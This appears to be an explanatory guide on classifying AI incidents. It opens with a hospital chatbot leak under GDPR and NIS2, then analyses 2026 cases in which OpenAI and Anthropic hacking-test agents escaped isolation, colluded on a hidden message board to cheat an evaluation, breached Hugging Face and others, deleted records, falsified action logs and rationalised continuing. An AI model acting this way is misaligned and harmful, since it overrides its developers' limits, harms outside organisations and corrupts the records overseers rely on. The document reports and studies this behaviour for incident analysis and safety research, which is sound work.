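The hospital therefore has two sets of deadlines for one leak, and the notices may go to different authorities. If it treated the leak only as a data protection matter, it could meet the 72-hour deadline and still send the NIS2 warning two days late.

The AI Act entry depends on what else the chatbot does. A tool that only answers questions about appointments and results is probably not high-risk. If it also sorted emergency patients by urgency, it would fall under Annex III. If it were part of a medical device that needs outside assessment, it would fall under Annex I, for which the National Law Review gives the later date of August 2028. Once Article 73 binds the supplier, it will also restrict repairs. The supplier must tell the authorities before it investigates by altering the system in a way that could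 affect later work on the causes. It should therefore save the faulty version before restoring the old filter.

Voluntary reporting schemes use other labels for the leak. On Bieringer and colleagues' form, it is an AI security incident if it breached legal duties that protect fundamental rights, and the entry for an attacker's intent is "no". Editors of the AI Incident Database would probably class it as a failure. They would exclude a leak of the same records through an ordinary web page with no AI component.

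If a second hospital received the same update and also leaked records, the form would link one vulnerability to two incidents. The AI Incident Database might record the second leak as a variant, its term for a separate event involving the same system, with similar causes and harm. Under the GDPR, each hospital would have to notify its own authority separately.

The first notices are due long before staff finish tracing the cause. The GDPR lets an organisation supply information in stages, and NIS2 has a separate final report for the likely root cause. On 11 November the hospital can write that it has confirmed the disclosure, suspects the update caused it, and has found no sign of malice but has not yet checked who approved the change. The count of 240 patients may rise as staff read more logs. Staff should draft every notice from one dated record of the facts, because the two authorities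 could receive different figures if each department keeps its own count.

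## Working through a case that was both

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had got into other organisations' computer systems. The agents were taking cybersecurity tests, in which a model tries to break into practice targets so that its developer can judge what safeguards it needs. Both companies intended the tests to run without internet access, but OpenAI's agents got round the isolation, and a misconfiguration at Anthropic had left the network open.

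OpenAI's agents reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Anthropic eventually found four smaller incidents affecting other organisations. Each event was both a performance failure and a breach, but no single organisation's records showed that at the start.

### What each side could record

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. Hugging Face could tell that a system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion, but not which model they ran on or who had launched them. It could still record a breach of confidentiality with high confidence and leave the entry for the person responsible blank. It also reported the incident to the police.

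| Organisation | What happened, from its side | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Someone else's agents reached internal datasets and credentials | Breach of confidentiality |
| OpenAI, as the agents' developer | Agents with a set task and a set method tried to cheat, and entered outside systems | Performance failure |
| OpenAI, as owner of its research systems | Agents held administrator rights that nobody had given them, and an internal service went down | Breach of integrity and availability |
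| Anthropic, as the models' developer | Models went beyond the exercise and acted on real systems | Performance failure |
| The organisations that Anthropic's models entered | Models read private data and, in one case, deleted records | Breach of confidentiality, and in that case of integrity |

Evidence that developers publish later can add to a victim's findings. In its August technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that agents also changed a private code repository at Hugging Face, although nobody merged or released the change. This is compatible with Hugging Face's account, which said only that it found no tampering with its *public* models and datasets. But the victim's file now needs an entry for integrity.

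The classification in Anthropic's row is the least certain. Its test instructions set a goal and didn't limit where the models could look for it, so by the instructions alone the models arguably did what Anthropic asked. The row counts as a performance failure because the models fell short of Anthropic's broader expectations of how they behave. Anthropic had no breach of its own, because the tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to its internal systems or customer data.

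It is harder to settle whether these events were attacks, since no person at either company wanted them to happen. The answer could matter under computer misuse law, but it does not affect the finding of a breach.

Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the intrusion from more than 17,000 logged events. The commercial models it tried first were no help because their providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, a problem other investigators may also meet. It switched to an openly available model on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. An auditor would do well to test such a model before needing it.

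### What early sorting cost at OpenAI

On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can exploit known weaknesses in software, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had compromised an internal software service the day before. On 4 July the volume of their activity took the service down, and the next day responders found an administrator-level compromise. OpenAI took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses it had found. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet by 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

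The June responders correctly identified where the activity came from, but that did not show whether anyone had authorised it. A company's own test can breach its access policy. The provisional entry could have read "evaluation activity, breach not ruled out", with a condition for revising it, such as any sign of an agent using administrator rights.

By 5 July OpenAI had recognised a breach and responded in the usual way, by closing the weaknesses and changing the credentials. That left the agents' behaviour unexplained. Agents that look for ways round a task will probably look again after someone closes one route. OpenAI says that an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the messages. If the July entry had been labelled "breach and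 performance failure", somebody would have had to explain the behaviour before the restart.

Stopping that one run in June probably wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, because the intrusion came from runs that OpenAI launched after 7 July, on a fresh copy of the service with the agents' earlier messages erased. Keeping the evaluation off until someone had explained the agents' conduct would have prevented the intrusion, at least that month. The alert must also have been harder to interpret at the time than it is in hindsight, because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that resembles hacking. OpenAI says only that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

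The company also took a while to connect the two events. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. After another alert on 19 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. This match is strong evidence that the events were connected, because each company had identified the two credentials from its own records.

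### What outside investigators found

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour: two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were sharing an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their reasoning text shows that they realised the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat on the evaluation and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

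Many of the agents had been given tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks were 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This doesn't prove that impossibility was the cause, because hard tasks also keep agents working longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board. Running the evaluation again without the unsolved tasks would be a better test.

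The two reports differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation's automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce correct answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. OpenAI used no such scorer. If Wijk and colleagues are right, the agents' false belief was a causal factor, because without it they could have submitted their answers and would have had much less reason to attack anyone. The repair would also be different, because guarding the solutions more closely would not have removed the agents' reason to study the scorer.

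The investigators also found that agents had deliberately falsified records of actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate such records affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs or periods, and an auditor should ask which before relying on a transcript.

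The outside investigators also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI responded, or the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. They could not query the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered some of the agents in the attack, to read most of the material. They caught it making errors and adopting the agents' viewpoint, and they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

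### How Anthropic changed its classification

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes three incidents that Anthropic found among 141,006 test runs. In each, a model was trying to find a hidden piece of text on a practice machine. The model had been told that it had no internet access, so it generally treated the real systems it reached as part of the exercise. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model, and an alignment failure is a model acting against its developer's intentions.

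A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still described an operational failure but added two alignment issues. The full analysis, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), followed on 9 September and called these issues *biased reasoning* and *recklessness*. Biased reasoning meant that models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness meant that they were willing to pursue the task even when that could cause harm.

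The first classification had relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning. The models kept calling the internet a simulation, so Anthropic concluded that they believed it was one. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis alone.

While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

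One encouraging detail from July also looks weaker now. An internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company, which Anthropic took as a sign that newer models might behave better. When researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays. If it had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would take 120 to 130 actions to reach an even chance of having stopped. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

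Public records may not reflect such changes. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written entry dated 1 September, attributes the events to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* includes a different kind of correction, clarifying that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape". An auditor who cites either should check its date and look for a later finding.

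### Re-running edited transcripts

Anthropic's best causal evidence comes from *resampling*. Researchers cut a recorded run at a chosen action, change something in the text before it, let the model continue many times, and count how often it takes each action. This applies the counterfactual test to one decision. The table covers Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the internal research model.

| Model and edit | What the researchers counted | Without the edit | With it |
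|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5: added evidence that the target was real | Says that the target may be real | About 11% | 88% |
| The same | Acts outside the test environment | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5: reminder of the task's scope, placed last | Stops | 0% | 90% |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stops | 0% | 40% |
| Opus 4.7: record showing an established business | Acts on the real company's site | 69% | 67% |
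| Opus 4.7: notice on the site forbidding access | The same | 69% | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7: operator's note forbidding access | The same | 69% | 0% |
| Research model: the company made to look fictitious | Backs off | 5.5% | 0% |
| Research model: a statement in its reasoning that the situation is real | Backs off | 5.5% | 100% |

The first two rows come from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to a harmful plan. If it had gone ahead only because it thought the target was simulated, evidence that the target was real should have held it back. The evidence changed what the model said but did not clearly change what it did, so Anthropic's July explanation is at best incomplete.

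The result is less stark than it looks, because a model can say that a target may be real without expecting to hurt anyone. Researchers also asked the replayed model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. Across replays from this point and an earlier one, it acknowledged that they might in 17 per cent of cases with the added evidence and 10 per cent without, a difference that could be chance. Mythos 5 apparently responded to certainty but not to strong hints. A single line stating that the target was live on the internet stopped the original plan in every replay, although in 22 per cent the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

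The model's response to the scope reminder faded quickly. The reminder stopped the model in 90 per cent of replays when it came last, 55 per cent when one turn of the model's own activity followed, 45 per cent after two turns and 40 per cent after three. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent actions outweigh an earlier instruction. If each figure came from, say, 20 replays, the drop from 90 to 40 per cent would be very unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences among 55, 45 and 40 could easily be.

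Opus 4.7, by contrast, already recognised that the company was real, so more evidence of that made no difference. Its behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission, which it had assumed because the company was reachable and shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. In replays, it questioned its authorisation or who owned the system only 1.5 per cent of the time. Teaching it to recognise the real internet would therefore do little to fix the problem.

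To measure bias more directly, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from its run. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces likely to come from real systems, while the model had clearly stated this in its reasoning during the run about 1 per cent of the time. Some of that gap is reasonable, because the copies had not read the instructions that ruled out internet access. The run's figure also counts only evidence that the model commented on. But both objections would also apply to the research model, whose gap was much smaller, at 66 per cent against 31. Anthropic adds that part of the difference between the models arises because it examined the research model only while that model was debating the question.

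### The limits of the replays, and the search for a cause in training

A replay begins in the middle of a run, with the model's earlier misconduct still in the text, so some of what the model does next may be a continuation of that misconduct. The edits and simulated replies also can't perfectly reproduce the original environment. Other language models graded most of the results, and Anthropic's staff could not check them all by hand. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate. Inserting text may also have an effect of its own. Adding a neutral sentence to the research model's reasoning raised its rate of backing off from 5.5 to 14 per cent, compared with 100 per cent after a statement that the situation was real.

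The researchers also used tools meant to read a model's internal state. The results were weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express. In 19 per cent of the actions where it called its environment simulated, one tool's output described the environment as real. Such tools can produce made-up content, and Anthropic does not treat the result as decisive.

Anthropic searched the training process for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Mild forms did occur in training, such as reasoning that a shortcut was technically within the rules. Reviewers' software flagged them in 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's early training episodes and 2.0 per cent of the late ones. If training had directly rewarded the habit, the rate would probably have risen. But it is unclear how closely these mild cases relate to the incident.

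A separate experiment showed that training can produce such conduct. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that it could pass by cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, that model carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, and none of the company's production models did so. Rewarded cheating is therefore a plausible contributor, but the experiment doesn't show that it caused any particular incident. OpenAI has somewhat more direct evidence about its own main model. During one training run that contributed to that model, attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common, and some earned a reward.

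Anthropic also ran the replays itself, on its own models. It has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR will have access to more transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported in October that METR researchers were also getting employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published a report on the four incidents.

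### Testing each causal factor

Three conditions at Anthropic need separate tests: the open network, the unstated scope and the models' behaviour.

If the network had had no route to the internet, the models could not have entered anyone else's systems, and the breaches would not have happened. But the misconfiguration matters less than this suggests. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access, so correcting a faulty setting would not have prevented them. The AI Incident Database lists that event separately and names agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Even if Anthropic's network had been sealed, the models might still have tried to act outside the exercise, which would have been a performance failure without a breach.

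Stating the scope would probably have made the incidents less likely, so its absence counts as a causal factor. In the replays, an operator's note stopped Opus 4.7 completely, and a reminder usually stopped Mythos 5 when it was the most recent thing the model had read. But the reminder lost more than half its effect after three turns, and a real instruction would have come at the start of a run of well over a thousand actions. The replays therefore don't show how much a sentence in the original instructions would have helped. OpenAI's case is a reason for doubt, because its agents were clearly told to use only one intended method and put enormous effort into getting around those instructions. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to state what is in scope in every prompt, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence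 becomes false if the isolation fails, and may then give a model reason to think the internet it sees is fake.

Researchers tested other models in the same position. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it declined to take the next step in about 23 per cent of replays by this experiment's measure. The newer Claude Opus 5 declined every time, Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 85 per cent of replays, and most older models in 53 to 67 per cent. With the network and the instructions held fixed, the choice of model therefore made a large difference. The improvement was not uniform, because Opus 5 almost never declined when researchers placed it in the research model's run. The replays also cover only a single turn, and each model continues from a history that another model wrote.

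The incidents suggest that another factor is being given a task the model can neither finish nor leave. The research model began looking elsewhere after its practice target shut down. When researchers added an instruction that let it end a broken task without penalty, it gave up within four turns in every replay from that point. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command failed, and it tried seven more times later in the run. A working way to quit might have prevented that breach without changing the model, the network or the stated scope. OpenAI's unsolvable tasks suggest the same factor, and Anthropic now wants its partners to confirm that a challenge can be solved before they run it.
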